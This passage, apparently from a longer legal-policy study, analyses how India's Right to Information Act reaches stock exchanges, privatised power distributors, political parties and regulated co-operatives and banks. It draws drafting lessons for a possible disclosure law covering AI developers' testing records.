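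The NSE had relied on the Supreme Court's 2013 distinction between a body that a statute creates and one that a statute merely governs. Shankar answered that the distinction applies to a private company that later comes under regulation, whereas this case concerned "recognition", because the NSE could not function as a stock exchange until SEBI recognised it.

His reasoning on control is less convincing. The judges in *K.C. Sharma* had listed the government's strong statutory powers to amend an exchange's bye-laws, replace its governing body and suspend its business. By the Delhi exchange's own account, the government and SEBI also chose eight of its seventeen directors, and SEBI had to approve a ninth. Those appointments would be good evidence of control under the 2013 test, which depends on who runs the body. But Shankar did not examine who appoints the NSE's directors. He applied the earlier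 finding to the NSE because the same two securities laws govern both exchanges. In a precedent that Khanna had quoted, the Supreme Court held that control must be "particular to the body in question" and that regulatory control alone is not enough.

Shankar also gave a lot of weight to the Supreme Court's approval of *K.C. Sharma* in 2005. In the passage he quotes, the Supreme Court agreed that the Delhi exchange was "amenable to the writ jurisdiction", meaning that a High Court can issue orders against it. Courts can issue such orders against private bodies that perform public functions, so the Supreme Court did not necessarily endorse the finding on control.

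*K.C. Sharma* was also a case about Article 12 of the Constitution. Shankar wrote that he found nothing in the 2013 judgment that excluded Article 12 cases, although the Supreme Court had put them aside when it interpreted "controlled". Six weeks earlier, the CIC had used Article 12 cases to reach the opposite result for the BCCI.

Neither judge based his decision on who owned the NSE. In the case Khanna decided, SEBI stated on affidavit that the government or government companies held more than half the shares, according to *SEBI's counter affidavit proves NSE as government entity in RTI case* (Dalal, 2010). By 2026 the NSE was telling the Supreme Court that it had no government shareholding. Both statements could be true, because they were made more than sixteen years apart and shares held by state-owned companies may or may not count as the government's. The distributors raised the same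 point about their 49%. A drafter can settle the question in one line by stating whether indirect holdings count.

On 31 July 2026, the Supreme Court again suspended the CIC's 2007 order while it considers the NSE's appeal. LiveLaw reports that Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, appearing for the NSE, said that court orders had protected it for nineteen years and that it already publishes extensive information on its website. The judges were not entirely sympathetic, and Thyagarajan quotes them as saying, "This shield is not going to stand for very long anyhow". That remark is not binding, and the NSE may still win.

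### Whether the two rulings fit together

The rulings differ in what the judges were willing to decide. They do not contradict each other about any company, because Kaurav never said that the distributors fall outside the Act.

| Issue | Electricity distributors, March 2026 | National Stock Exchange, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government shareholding | 49% noted, with no conclusion drawn | Not a ground for the decision |
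| Licence or recognition | No discussion of licences | Recognition constituted the NSE as an authority |
| Board seats | No discussion | Mentioned only for the Delhi Stock Exchange |
| Control | Left to the CIC | "Deep and pervasive" |
| Inherited assets | Left to the CIC, with precedents as guidance | Did not arise |
| Public function | Noted as an argument | Helped to make the NSE an authority |

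The harder question is whether the reasoning in the July decision would also make electricity distributors public authorities. A distributor needs a licence to supply electricity, much as an exchange needs recognition to run a market. If the test is whether a company needs official permission to operate, the licence and the recognition are equivalent. The NSE's lawyer warned that stockbrokers, insurers and mutual funds would all become public authorities on that view. Kerala's co-operatives are an even better counterexample. A society cannot operate as a registered co-operative until the registrar registers it, but the Supreme Court held that registration did not make the societies public authorities.

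Khanna's first step offers a better distinction, based on power over other businesses. Recognition let the NSE make rules for brokers and penalise them, while an insurer's licence only lets it sell insurance. On this narrower reading, the NSE is an authority and an insurer is not. The distributors look more like the insurer, because they can cut off a customer who does not pay but do not regulate an industry. Shankar endorsed Khanna's finding that the NSE was an authority, but based his answer on the need for permission, which is the broader and weaker ground.

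The distributors' opponents still have an argument that was not available against an insurer. Delhi's reform law provided for the transfer that gave the distributors their networks and customers, so the state was more involved in forming them than SEBI was in forming the NSE. The opponents would also have to show that a distributor is an authority or something similar, because Khanna did not think the first part of section 2(h) covered every private body set up by an official order. The fact that the distributors took over the work of a state electricity board might be enough to show this.

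The line between regulation and control is no easier to apply. The Supreme Court treated the power of Kerala's registrar to replace a co-operative's management as supervision, but the Delhi High Court treated the government's power to replace an exchange's governing body as control. The government has further powers over exchanges, such as rewriting their bye-laws and nominating up to three board members, though three nominees would not normally outvote the rest. If such powers amount to control, the distributors may also be under government control, because their regulator decides what they may charge. If the test is who manages the company, they probably are not, because Reliance and Tata manage them.

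The way the judges classified the question best explains the different outcomes. Kaurav treated a company's status as a matter of fact and law that needed evidence. Shankar, who finished hearing the NSE's appeal ten days after Kaurav's ruling, called it "a pure question of law". That description suits recognition, since a recognition order has the same legal effect for every exchange, but it suits control and financing poorly, because control depends on a company's own board and shareholders and financing depends on its accounts. A tribunal deciding a company's status should therefore hear evidence on control and financing, even if it can settle the effect of a licence from the statute alone.

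### Adding a test of public function

Performing a public function is not a criterion in either part of section 2(h). Khanna said that under the second part, on ownership, control and funding, a body's activities are "inconsequential and immaterial". He treated public function as relevant to the word "authority" in the first part, but it could help the requester there only because there was also a recognition order. The NSE's lawyer objected on appeal that function is not a criterion in the definition. Shankar replied that stock exchanges do perform a public function, which did not really answer the objection.

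Other Indian law does look at function. In a corruption case, the Delhi High Court described the NSE as performing vital public functions and not as an ordinary commercial venture, according to SCC Online's *NSE Discharges Public Duty*. But it left the trial to decide, on evidence, whether the NSE's managing director was a "public servant" under the anti-corruption statute. A function test in a public-records law could lead to the same kind of inquiry.

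The best argument for adding one is that privatisation can remove a right of access without changing how much people depend on the service. If the Delhi Vidyut Board had survived until 2005, the RTI Act would have covered it automatically as a state board. Its former customers still get power through the same substations and cannot choose another company's wires. The New Delhi Municipal Council, which supplies the centre of the city, is a statutory body, so its customers can ask it for records of power cuts. Tata Power's customers cannot get the same records from their distributor while it counts as a private body.

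A function test would also stop a government from escaping disclosure by changing the legal form of a service. Khanna quoted a 1981 Supreme Court judgment in which the judges worried that the state could weaken fundamental rights by acting through corporations. They preferred to ask why a body had been created, not how. The same approach would treat a privatised utility according to the job it took over. In *SEBI Must Wake Up To Public Accountability In MIIs*, Sanchety drew a similar conclusion for financial markets from the July ruling and called for exchanges and other market infrastructure institutions to comply with the Act.

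Vagueness is the most serious objection. Khanna used a textbook definition, under which a body performs a public function when it "seeks to achieve some collective benefit for the public" and people accept its authority to do so. The textbook's examples include universities, Lloyd's of London and churches. A law with that wording might cover a parish church, while a power company could argue that it seeks profit rather than collective benefit, even though the test is meant to deal with privatised utilities. Years of litigation would follow, probably with more stays.

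Cost also matters, though less. A newly covered company would have to answer requests on time and publish everything that section 4 requires, and application fees would not cover the expense. A regulated monopoly would probably try to recover it through its tariffs, so its customers would pay. That may be fair when customers have no other supplier, but it is harder to justify when a firm has many competitors and customers can leave if it tells them too little.

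Opponents also say that regulators already watch these companies, and in Delhi that argument has some merit. In 2025 the Supreme Court told electricity regulators to carry out a "strict and intensive audit" of how distributors had gone so long without recovering certain past costs from customers, according to Informist's *Power bills in Delhi to rise as tribunal refuses relief*. A regulator with power over tariffs can demand accounts that no ordinary requester would know how to ask for, and it has staff who can check them.

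But customers cannot tell whether a regulator did its job if its audit stays in its files. SCC Online describes a CIC order that told the Delhi Electricity Regulatory Commission to publish more when it consulted the public on tariffs. The CIC wanted people to see material on the regulator's check of the companies' costs, a consultant's failure to submit its report, and what the distributors had spent on fighting a state audit and the RTI ruling in court. The court's record on Indian Kanoon shows that the regulator challenged the order in the Delhi High Court, arguing that the CIC had no power to interfere with its tariff process. Requesters also cannot count on a regulator to obtain records it does not have. *Public Authority Not Obliged To Collect Information From Private Body* (Vaishya, 2026) reports that the Bombay High Court held in August 2026, in a case about SEBI, that a public authority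 need not collect information from a private body to answer a request.

There is a strong case for some test based on a company's function when the company is a utility whose customers cannot switch, but the textbook definition is too loose to enact. A law could instead cover a company only if its users have no realistic alternative supplier and it either took over the service from a public body or has legal powers over others that ordinary firms lack. The law could require disclosure only of records about that service, so a conglomerate that runs one power network would not have to disclose records about its other businesses.

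Delhi's distributors would meet both conditions, and an insurer with many rivals would fail the first. The NSE would be harder to classify. It has the necessary powers over brokers, but investors may have a realistic alternative if they can easily trade the same shares on another exchange. The judges in *K.C. Sharma* thought that recognition gave exchanges a monopoly in practice, because no unrecognised body may do their work. Competition between recognised exchanges could still give investors a choice, and a tribunal would need market evidence to decide whether it does.

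## Applying the definition to political parties

The Central Information Commission (2013) declared six national political parties to be public authorities on 3 June of that year. It relied heavily on the parties' public function, and also on the land, housing, tax relief and airtime that the government gave them. None of the parties complied, and by early 2026 the Supreme Court had not decided whether the commission was right.

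### Two requests and six parties

The six parties were the Indian National Congress, which led the government at the time; the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which won power in 2014; the Communist Party of India (CPI); the separate Communist Party of India (Marxist), or CPI(M); the Nationalist Congress Party (NCP); and the Bahujan Samaj Party (BSP).

In October 2010 Anil Bairwal, acting for the Association for Democratic Reforms (ADR), asked all six parties where their ten largest donations since 2004–05 had come from. He also asked for the names and addresses of everyone who had given more than Rs 1 lakh (Rs 100,000) in a single donation. ADR is an NGO that litigates over elections and party funding.

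Subhash Chandra Agrawal, an RTI activist, sent a more mixed list of requests to the Congress and the BJP in May 2011. He asked the BJP for old manifestos, the promises it had not kept, outlines of its income and spending, and whatever it knew about corruption among its legislators. Some of these requests would probably have failed even if he had sent them to a government department, which does not have to write an assessment of its own promises.

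The CPI told Bairwal the sources of its ten largest donations. The Congress told both men that the Act did not cover it, and the BJP told Agrawal the same. The NCP replied that it was a non-government organisation without staff to spare, and that Bairwal could get what he wanted from the Election Commission and the tax authorities. The other three parties did not answer Bairwal.

Three commissioners heard the two complaints together in September and November 2012. They then asked each party for details of its land, donations and other income. Only the CPI(M) supplied figures. The NCP said it had no duty to do so, and the other four did not reply. Most of the evidence therefore came from government offices, much of it through RTI requests that Agrawal and Bairwal had already made to the land office, the tax department and the state broadcasters.

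### What the parties received

The commissioners had the following figures. The land values are Bairwal's estimates, and the rents leave out furniture charges.

| Party | Market value of land in Delhi (Rs crore) | Monthly rent paid for government premises, 2013 (Rs) | Income tax saved, 2006–07 to 2008–09 (Rs crore) | Free airtime, 2009 election (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 1,036 | 140,005 for four | 300.9 | 3.0 |
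| BJP | 557 | 111,620 for two | 141.3 | 2.6 |
| CPI(M) | 241 | 1,550 for one | 18.1 | 1.3 |
| CPI | 78 | 1,550 for one | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| BSP | None listed | 1,320 for one | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| NCP | None listed | 1,320 for one | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Bairwal valued the land by multiplying its area by Rs 60,000 a square foot, a rate he took from property consultants. This method is crude, since prices may have risen after the government allotted the plots and, as the CPI(M) pointed out, the party held only a lease. But the discount was so large that a rough estimate is enough to show it. The CPI(M) paid Rs 53.8 lakh, plus about Rs 1.35 lakh a year in ground rent, for a plot that Bairwal valued at Rs 164 crore. Even if his estimate was ten times too high, the party's initial payment was less than 4% of the plot's value.

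The tax figures assume that, without the exemption, each party would have paid the top rate of 30% on all its income. The commissioners considered this exemption the most important benefit. They admitted that nobody had shown them market rents for the land or the houses, but they "strongly believe[d]" that the parties paid too little. The commissioners were probably right, since two national parties each paid Rs 1,320 a month for premises in Delhi, but nobody had measured the subsidy.

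To decide whether the help was substantial, the commissioners followed High Court rulings that funding need not exceed half of a body's money. They took this to mean that any funding that was not "insubstantial" was enough, and all six parties met that standard.

### The argument from public role

The commissioners could have stopped there, but they also held that the parties were public authorities because of what they do. Parties decide which problems to put before voters, and the winners turn their programmes into government policy. Under the Tenth Schedule of the Constitution, a legislator who votes against the party's instructions can lose their seat. The commissioners thought it inconsistent to demand openness from every part of the state while exempting the parties that control it.

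The commissioners also pointed to the parties' legal position. An association must register with the Election Commission to contest elections as a party. Recognised parties get a reserved symbol, and a party must report donations above Rs 20,000. The commissioners conceded that no statute or government notification had created the parties, and that the government neither owned nor controlled them. But they reasoned that registration was close enough "in spirit" to creation by the government.

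### How the parties answered

In the fullest reply, the NCP's lawyer, Amit Anand Tiwari, argued that tax relief is not finance, because farmers are also exempt from income tax and are not considered public authorities. He added that free airtime is normal in democracies such as Canada, and that the government also provides cheap premises to journalists. He put the government's contribution at less than 1.55% of the NCP's funding.

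The comparison with farmers is a good argument against counting exemptions given to a whole class, but not against counting relief that the government grants specifically to one body.

The commissioners spent more time on a related comparison with charities, many of which are exempt from tax and outside the Act. They replied that charities must meet strict conditions, whereas a party need only report its larger donors. They overstated the difference, because the tax provision they had just quoted also requires a party to keep proper books and have its accounts audited. In any case, the conditions do not affect the value of the exemption.

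Tiwari also warned that rivals would flood the party with requests at election time, and that donors might face harassment if their names became public. The commissioners answered that possible misuse is no reason to question a statute. This did not address the objection, which was about whether Parliament had meant the statute to cover parties.

The CPI(M) later gave the Supreme Court a more precise version of this objection. It accepted that party accounts should be open to the public, according to the affidavit in People's Democracy's *CPI(M) Files Counter Affidavit on Political parties under RTI* (2016). But it objected to requests about why it had selected a candidate or how it reached decisions internally, ThePrint reports. The objection has force because an information officer may not ask why somebody wants a record, so a rival's supporters could request these records. The RTI Act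 has exemptions for trade secrets and for some information shared in confidence, but Parliament wrote none for election strategy. A legislature that extends a disclosure law to a new kind of body needs to check whether the existing exemptions fit it.

### Whether the reasoning survives the Kerala judgment

Four months after the CIC's order, the Supreme Court decided the case about Kerala's co-operatives. It required real dependence on government money and held that being registered under a statute is different from being created by it. The second holding defeats the "in spirit" argument, at least as the commissioners made it.

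The Delhi High Court's July 2026 ruling on the National Stock Exchange (NSE) offers some support for a revised version based on official recognition. But the exchange's recognition rested on a power of the central government, while the Election Commission registers parties under its own powers. Section 2(h) requires a notification or order by the "appropriate Government". Tiwari had also pointed out that a party cannot remove a legislator itself. It can only apply to the Speaker, who decides, so its legal power over others is weaker than an exchange's power to penalise brokers.

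Section 2(h) contains no test of function, so it gives no basis for the argument from public role. The commissioners nevertheless used that argument to fill a gap in the evidence. They said that even if the NCP's funding figure of 1.55% was correct, the party would still qualify because of its public functions and the other reasons they gave. If a public role can make up for funding that small, the funding test has very little effect.

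They also rejected the 1.55% because the NCP had not produced figures to support it. Under the Kerala judgment, the requester or the government must prove that a body is a public authority. The CIC could fairly have held the NCP's refusal to provide accounts against it, but the refusal does not show how much public money the party received.

The commissioners never expressed the money as a share of each party's resources, but the public-share fraction gives a rough idea. The table below shows each party's average yearly income, calculated from its tax saving at the 30% rate. The figures assume that the land's yearly benefit was 3% of Bairwal's valuation, and they exclude the small ground rents, the houses and the airtime. Some plots date from after the tax years, so the results are only illustrative.

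| Party | Yearly income (Rs crore) | Yearly benefit of land (Rs crore) | Public share without tax relief | Public share with tax relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 334 | 31 | 9% | 36% |
| BJP | 157 | 17 | 10% | 37% |
| BSP | 44 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| CPI(M) | 20 | 7 | 26% | 48% |
| NCP | 11 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| CPI | 0.3 | 2.4 | 90% | 93% |

Tax relief alone puts every party at 30%, because the commissioners applied the same rate to all of them. Any organisation that would otherwise pay the top rate on all its income would also reach 30%, however small or independent it was. Tax relief is also a general benefit that every registered party can claim, which makes it even weaker evidence under the Kerala judgment. Without tax relief, the parties' shares range from 0% to 90%.

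The land is better evidence, but only for four of the six parties. The commissioners wrote that the parties had received large tracts of land in Delhi, but the government's list contained no plots for the NCP or the BSP. The land office also said that it had charged its standard rate for institutions, so a party could argue that its plot came under a general policy, as the Delhi High Court held in 2018 about a hospital's cheap lease.

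On these figures, the CPI seems to have relied heavily on public land, though it might have managed in a cheaper office. Its general secretary agreed in March 2011 that it was a public authority, but his successor took the opposite position eighteen months later. The CPI(M)'s case is arguable. The Congress and the BJP, whose records would interest the most people, would probably have survived without any of the benefits. After paying about Rs 100 crore in tax and Rs 31 crore in rent, the Congress would still have had about Rs 200 crore a year. A requester's best hope against those two parties is the 2019 judgment on aided colleges, in which the Supreme Court said that a very large sum can be substantial even if the share is modest.

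The order as written would therefore probably fail on appeal. A new order that examined each party separately, with proper valuations, might succeed against some of them. But the Kerala judgment did not automatically cancel the existing order, and a party that wanted to rely on the judgment had to go to court.

### Refusal, and an attempt to change the law

The CIC gave the parties six weeks to appoint information officers and appeal authorities. The new officers then had four weeks to answer the original requests. The parties also had to publish the information that section 4 requires.

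The parties did not comply with the order. None appointed an officer, and there is no sign that any obtained a stay. In a later submission to the CIC, the Association for Democratic Reforms complained that parties unhappy with the order should have gone to a High Court or the Supreme Court. The NSE did so, and *Supreme Court Stays CIC Order Holding NSE Amenable To RTI Act* (Shrivastava, 2026) covers its latest stay.

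In 2013 the government introduced a bill to exclude political parties from the Act's definition of a public authority. According to Newslaundry's *BJP government toes the Congress line* (2015), the parties unanimously supported the bill, which would have applied retrospectively and nullified the CIC's order. After a public outcry, the bill went to a parliamentary committee on 12 September, little more than three months after the order. The committee recommended that the Lok Sabha pass it, but the house did not take it up before its dissolution in 2014, and the bill lapsed. The outcry probably helped save the order by delaying the bill. There is no evidence that a majority of legislators opposed it.

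The complainants went back to the CIC, which held hearings in November 2014 and January 2015. The parties sent nobody to either. On 16 March 2015 the CIC repeated that the parties were public authorities but said that the RTI Act did not give it enough power to deal with contempt and non-compliance. The next month the government confirmed to Parliament that the CIC had called the matter an "unusual case of wilful noncompliance" (Lok Sabha, *CIC Judgement on Political Parties*, 2015).

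The gap comes partly from how the Act was drafted. Parliament made the individual official who wrongly refuses a request liable to a fine, so if a party never appoints an official, there is nobody obvious to punish. The arrangement is designed for a government department that already has staff and accepts that the Act applies to it.

### A decade in the Supreme Court

ADR and Agrawal petitioned the Supreme Court on 19 May 2015, asking it to declare all national and regional parties public authorities. ADR also wanted parties to disclose every donation, including those under Rs 20,000. In July the judges asked the government, the Election Commission and the six parties to respond.

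The government, now led by the BJP, replied in August and took the same position as its Congress-led predecessor. According to a news report republished by the Association for Democratic Reforms, the government's affidavit accused the CIC of a "very liberal interpretation" of section 2(h) and said that nobody had envisaged covering parties when Parliament passed the Act. The government also warned that rivals could file malicious requests. A commentary in The Tribune countered that the CIC had read the definition literally, since the parties met its conditions. That is a fair defence of the finding on finance, but it hardly supports a finding that the parties met another condition "in spirit".

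The affidavit's most important argument was that other laws already provide for adequate transparency. The government cited the Representation of the People Act and the Income Tax Act, according to Governance Now's *Govt fears misuse of RTI and seeks to keep out political parties* (2015). Parties must report donations above Rs 20,000 to the Election Commission, which publishes the reports on its website. They must also submit accounts of their election spending.

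These duties did not reveal where most of the parties' money came from. ADR had compared the parties' tax returns with their donation reports and told the CIC that, on average, reported donations made up only about 20% of their income. The argument that these duties were enough became weaker in 2017, when Parliament exempted a new type of donation, the electoral bond, from the reports. The Supreme Court was due to hear a challenge to small anonymous cash donations on 31 August 2026, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

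Four years after ADR's petition, Upadhyay (2019) asked the Court in *Ashwini Kumar Upadhyay v. Union of India* to declare every registered party a public authority and to have the Election Commission deregister parties that break the election and disclosure laws. Deregistration would be a powerful sanction for breaching the duty to disclose, but an election regulator that could abolish a party over its handling of records would be dangerously powerful.

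The case then moved slowly. In 2023 the judges set a detailed hearing for 1 August, and The Leaflet (2023) quotes the Solicitor General's objection that "CIC orders cannot be used to seek a writ from this court". If the judges agree, the CIC's order could remain binding in theory, but the requesters would have no clear way to enforce it. In February 2025 the Court told the parties to complete their written arguments and planned a final hearing for the week of 21 April. In May the Chief Justice, who was about to retire, deferred it again and said the petitions might come up on 15 May, according to Metro Vaartha's *Supreme Court defers hearing on PILs*. In early 2026 ADR's list of cases showed that its petition was still waiting for a date, more than ten years after it was filed and more than fifteen after Bairwal first asked about the donations.

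### How the electoral bonds data came out

In the meantime, ADR obtained a large amount of donor information through a separate legal challenge. Electoral bonds were notes that a person or company bought from the government-owned State Bank of India and gave to a party to cash. The public did not learn who had paid whom. ADR challenged the scheme in 2017, and on 15 February 2024 the Supreme Court of India struck it down in *Association for Democratic Reforms v. Union of India* (2024) because the secrecy violated voters' constitutional right to information.

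The Supreme Court ordered the State Bank of India to give the Election Commission the name of each buyer and the date and value of each electoral bond bought since April 2019, along with details of the bonds that each party had cashed. The Election Commission had to publish the data on its website. The court did not need to decide whether a party is a public authority to order this disclosure.

The bank asked for an extension until 30 June. On 11 March the judges refused and gave it one day. The Election Commission published the first lists on 14 March. A week later it released the bonds' serial numbers, which let readers match donors to parties. The process took about five weeks from the judgment.

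| | CIC order, 2013 | Electoral bonds judgment, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Six political parties | A state-owned bank and the Election Commission |
| What they had to release | Any record not exempt, on request, and the section 4 information | Specified data on one type of donation |
| Legal basis | The definition in section 2(h) | Voters' constitutional right to information |
| Result | No party complied | Publication in about five weeks |

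The comparison does not isolate the effect of narrow orders versus broad ones, because the Supreme Court can punish contempt and the CIC said it could not. The bank requested a delay even under that threat, which suggests that it might have been much slower without it. The judgment also came more than six years after the petition. But directing the order at the bank clearly helped. The bank had no electoral stake and already held the details of every sale, so the parties' refusal to appoint information officers made no difference.

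The data covered far less than the CIC's order would have. It answered part of Bairwal's question about large donors, but only for one kind of donation and a limited period. It contained nothing about cash gifts, party spending or candidate selection, and its release created no right to request other information.

### Drafting for bodies that will resist

The dispute over the parties is a good reason to specify in the statute who it covers. A body that can plausibly argue that the law does not apply to it has an excuse for doing nothing while the argument continues, and the parties' excuse had lasted more than a decade. South Africa avoided this dispute by naming political parties in its access law. A law on AI testing could similarly name the kind of developer it covers. It should also make the company itself liable for failing to appoint someone to handle requests.

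A body that is clearly covered by a law can still seek to change it. Parties are an extreme case because their members sit in Parliament. In March 2014 the Delhi High Court held that the BJP and the Congress had accepted foreign donations illegally. Parliament changed the foreign donations law retrospectively in 2016 and 2018, and ADR is challenging those changes as an attempt to overturn the judgment. An AI developer has no votes in a legislature, but it can lobby legislators to change or repeal a statutory duty.

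A constitutional right is harder for Parliament to remove than a statutory one. In 2002 the Supreme Court required election candidates to disclose their criminal records, education and finances. Parliament then passed a law that kept only the criminal-records requirement, but in 2003 the Court struck it down and restored the full requirement. Relying on courts to protect disclosure of AI testing records in the same way would be risky, because the Court based the right on voters' need to assess candidates.

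A narrower duty may also meet less resistance. The CPI(M) was willing to open its accounts but not its discussions of candidates. The RTI Act did not let the CIC order disclosure of finances alone. If it had, the other parties would have had to defend secrecy about money without the better argument about campaign strategy. A statute for AI developers could cover evaluation results and incident reports but not business plans.

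Sending the order to someone else works only if that person has the records. The State Bank of India had them because every bond passed through it, but no bank could list the people who gave a party small sums in cash. An outside evaluator may hold the results of the tests it ran on an AI model, but internal red-team reports and raw logs usually stay with the developer. A legislature can prevent this problem by requiring developers to deposit specified records with a public body, or by giving a regulator the power to demand them. *Cooperative Society Cannot Deny RTI Information To Member As 'Personal'* (Mittal, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court relied on a regulator's access of this kind in October 2026, when it ruled that a co-operative cannot refuse a member records as "personal" if the registrar can access them.

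## Obtaining a private body's records through its regulator

In 2013 the Supreme Court of India held that Kerala's co-operative societies were private bodies, but it left citizens able to request their records from the Registrar of Co-operative Societies, the public authority that supervises them. The court accepted that the registrar may collect those records from a society as far as the law permits.

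The regulator route comes from the closing words of section 2(f) of the RTI Act, which define "information" to include a private body's records if a public authority can obtain them under another law, such as a banking or co-operatives law.

Section 2(j), however, gives citizens a right only to information "held by or under the control of any public authority", so a regulator can argue that it neither holds nor controls a contract kept by a bank. But on that reading the words about private bodies would add almost nothing, since section 2(f) already covers every document in the regulator's own files. The 2013 judgment avoided this result by treating anything the registrar can lawfully obtain from a society as information the registrar holds or controls. The Kerala High Court (2024) relied on that passage and concluded that, for each request, an officer must read the regulator's own statute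 to see what the regulator may demand.

Suppose a food regulator inspected a private dairy and kept a copy of one laboratory report. By law, it can also demand the dairy's other hygiene tests, but it never has, and it has no power to see the dairy's advertising plans. A citizen who asks the regulator for the laboratory report has a strong case, and one who asks for the advertising plans will fail. Indian courts have disagreed about whether a citizen can obtain the other hygiene tests through the regulator.

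### Records the regulator already holds

The leading case on records in a regulator's files is *Reserve Bank of India v. Jayantilal Mistry* (2015). Requesters wanted lists of large defaulters and the reports that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, writes after inspecting other banks. The RBI invoked the RTI Act's exemption for information held in a fiduciary capacity, arguing that the banks had entrusted it with their information and that it had to protect their interests.

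The Supreme Court rejected the argument that banks give RBI inspectors information in confidence. According to Policy Circle's *RBI's push for banking transparency and the right to information*, the judges reasoned that the RBI produces inspection reports as part of its statutory work and owes its main duty to the public. Banks cannot refuse an RBI inspection, so it would be odd to say they confide in the inspectors. The judges also rejected the warning that disclosure would destabilise the financial system.

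The same reasoning should apply to any record that the law forces a company to hand over. It is much weaker for records that a company provides voluntarily, because the company may have shared them only after the regulator promised to keep them private. Several government bodies that test AI models depend on voluntary access.

Requesters won the case but did not get the reports. The RBI kept refusing some requests on the same fiduciary ground, and Business Standard describes a contempt petition over its inspection reports on ICICI Bank, Axis Bank, HDFC Bank and the State Bank of India. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the RBI had committed contempt by exempting material the Court had told it to disclose. A lawyer for the requesters later reminded the judges of this ruling at a hearing recorded in Supreme Court of India (2022).

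HDFC Bank and others then challenged *Mistry* in petitions to the Supreme Court in 2019. In September 2022, the judges allowed the petitions to continue because the court had not weighed the right to information against privacy in *Mistry*. On 10 March 2026, in *HDFC Bank Ltd. & Ors. Versus Union of India & Ors* (2026), two judges referred the petitions to a three-judge bench, which could overrule *Mistry* because two judges decided that case.

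By then the RBI had changed sides. Business Today's *Battle over NPAs* (2026) reports that four banks (Bank of Baroda, the State Bank of India, RBL Bank and Yes Bank) went to the CIC to stop disclosures that the RBI was willing to make. The RBI rejected Yes Bank's claim of confidentiality, saying there was "no ambiguity in the judgement", but the bank then argued that *Mistry* was in doubt, according to ETV Bharat. In January 2026 the CIC sided with the banks for the time being. It barred the release of inspection reports, lists of bad loans and details of penalties until the Supreme Court had decided the petitions, News Arena India (2026) reports.

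So a company can delay disclosure for years even if the regulator has the record, wants to release it and has a Supreme Court judgment in its favour. A company's right to object to releasing its confidential information is fair, but the CIC's order turned that right into a freeze on disclosure for every bank. A better rule would let the tribunal suspend release of only the disputed passages, for a fixed period, while the rest of the report is published.

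### Records the regulator could demand

The CIC had ordered the securities regulator, SEBI, to collect information from the Bombay Stock Exchange and pass it to requesters. On 18 August 2026 two judges of the Bombay High Court quashed those orders. Joshi reports in *Public authority can't be forced to get info from third parties* that SEBI objected to becoming an information-gathering agent for the public. The judges agreed, accepting that SEBI's statute lets it call for information from others but holding that SEBI need not use this power for a requester. In their view, a public authority has to supply only the information it already holds when the request arrives.

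The judges relied on Supreme Court rulings that an authority need not "collect or collate" information it does not have. The best-known passage comes from *CBSE v. Aditya Bandopadhyay* (2011), a case about a school examination board. The Court said that the Act gives access only to existing information and that an authority need not draw inferences for an applicant.

That passage gives a regulator good reason to refuse to compile new statistics, but less reason to refuse a request for a particular contract that a private company has signed. The contract already exists, and Parliament specifically included private bodies' records in the definition of information. The examination board case concerned the board's own records, so the judges had no reason to consider how that part of the definition applies when a regulator can demand a document from someone else.

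Ten weeks later the Supreme Court decided a case about that kind of document. P. R. Ramachandran, a member of the Muppathadam Service Co-operative Bank in Kerala, had asked the registrar's office for the minutes of the bank's last general meeting and its agreement with the labour co-operative that was constructing a building for it. An officer asked the bank for both documents but did not get them, and told Ramachandran that the minutes were not available in the office.

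The State Information Commission rejected his appeal in September 2023 because the office did not have the documents. A single judge upheld the refusal, but in July 2024 two judges of the Kerala High Court found the commission's reasoning unsound and told it to reconsider. This time the commission ordered disclosure. The bank challenged the order, lost before another single judge and again before two judges on appeal, and then took the case to the Supreme Court.

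In *The Muppathadam Service Co-Operative Bank Ltd. Versus The State Chief Information Commissioner* (2026), the bank mainly argued that the registrar's power to obtain its records was conditional. It cited an earlier ruling by five Supreme Court judges that an authority's access to a private body's information counts under the RTI Act only if it is free of restrictions and preconditions. Kerala's co-operatives law, the bank argued, lets the registrar demand documents only after deciding that an inquiry is needed. Because the registrar had made no such decision, the bank argued that he had no access.

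The commission's lawyer replied that section 66 also gives the registrar a general power of supervision that does not depend on an inquiry. Ramachandran added that later amendments let the registrar inspect societies periodically. His lawyers had stressed in the High Court that an inspector has "free access" to a society's books and documents, according to Moneylife's *Registrar of Cooperative Societies Must Provide Information to Society Members*.

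The High Court had reasoned, in answer to the bank, that a registrar who could see documents only during an inquiry could not find out whether an inquiry was necessary. The judges therefore read "can access" to cover whatever the registrar is entitled to obtain, whether or not he has the papers or has opened an inquiry. On 26 October 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the bank's appeal, as Indian Cooperative's *SC Upholds Co-op Member's Right to Bank Records; Dismisses Appeal* (2026) reports.

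The bank also claimed that the documents were commercially confidential or personal. In the High Court, Justice D. K. Singh had found nothing confidential in the agreement or the minutes, according to Verdictum's *Cooperative Society Registrar Can Collect Information From Society*. This finding matters for later cases because a regulator's power to get a document only makes it "information", and the exemptions still apply. A building contract is easier to release than a customer's loan file.

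### How far the Kerala ruling reaches

Both Mittal and Indian Cooperative describe the Supreme Court's decision as a ruling about members of co-operatives. Ramachandran was a member, so the judges did not have to decide what a non-member could obtain. An officer who receives a request from a journalist or a rival bank could therefore argue that the decision does not apply.

The statute gives that officer little help. Section 3 grants the right to "all citizens", and section 2(f) depends on what the regulator can access, regardless of who asks. Members also have a separate right under section 19B of Kerala's law to see the by-laws, the register of members, the latest audited balance sheet and the accounts of their own transactions. That list does not include building contracts or minutes. In the Kerala High Court's *The Muppathadam Service Co-operative Bank Ltd v The State Chief Information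 Commissioner* (2024), the bank argued unsuccessfully that the list limited what a member could get.

Membership could still matter when an officer applies the exemptions. A member helps govern the society, so it is hard to justify withholding the minutes of a members' meeting from that member as "personal" information. The ruling is therefore secure for members. It probably extends to other citizens too, but they can't make this argument and so may be refused more often under the exemptions.

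The regulator's powers also limit what a requester can obtain. The registrar's power of inspection is broad and continuous. If a regulator can demand papers only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, a requester cannot create those grounds. The five-judge ruling that the bank cited would be a much better defence for a company under that kind of regulator. The regulator's power must also cover the particular document. In 2013 the Supreme Court found no provision that let the registrar call for details of members' bank accounts, which Sunil Kumar had wanted from the Mulloor society.

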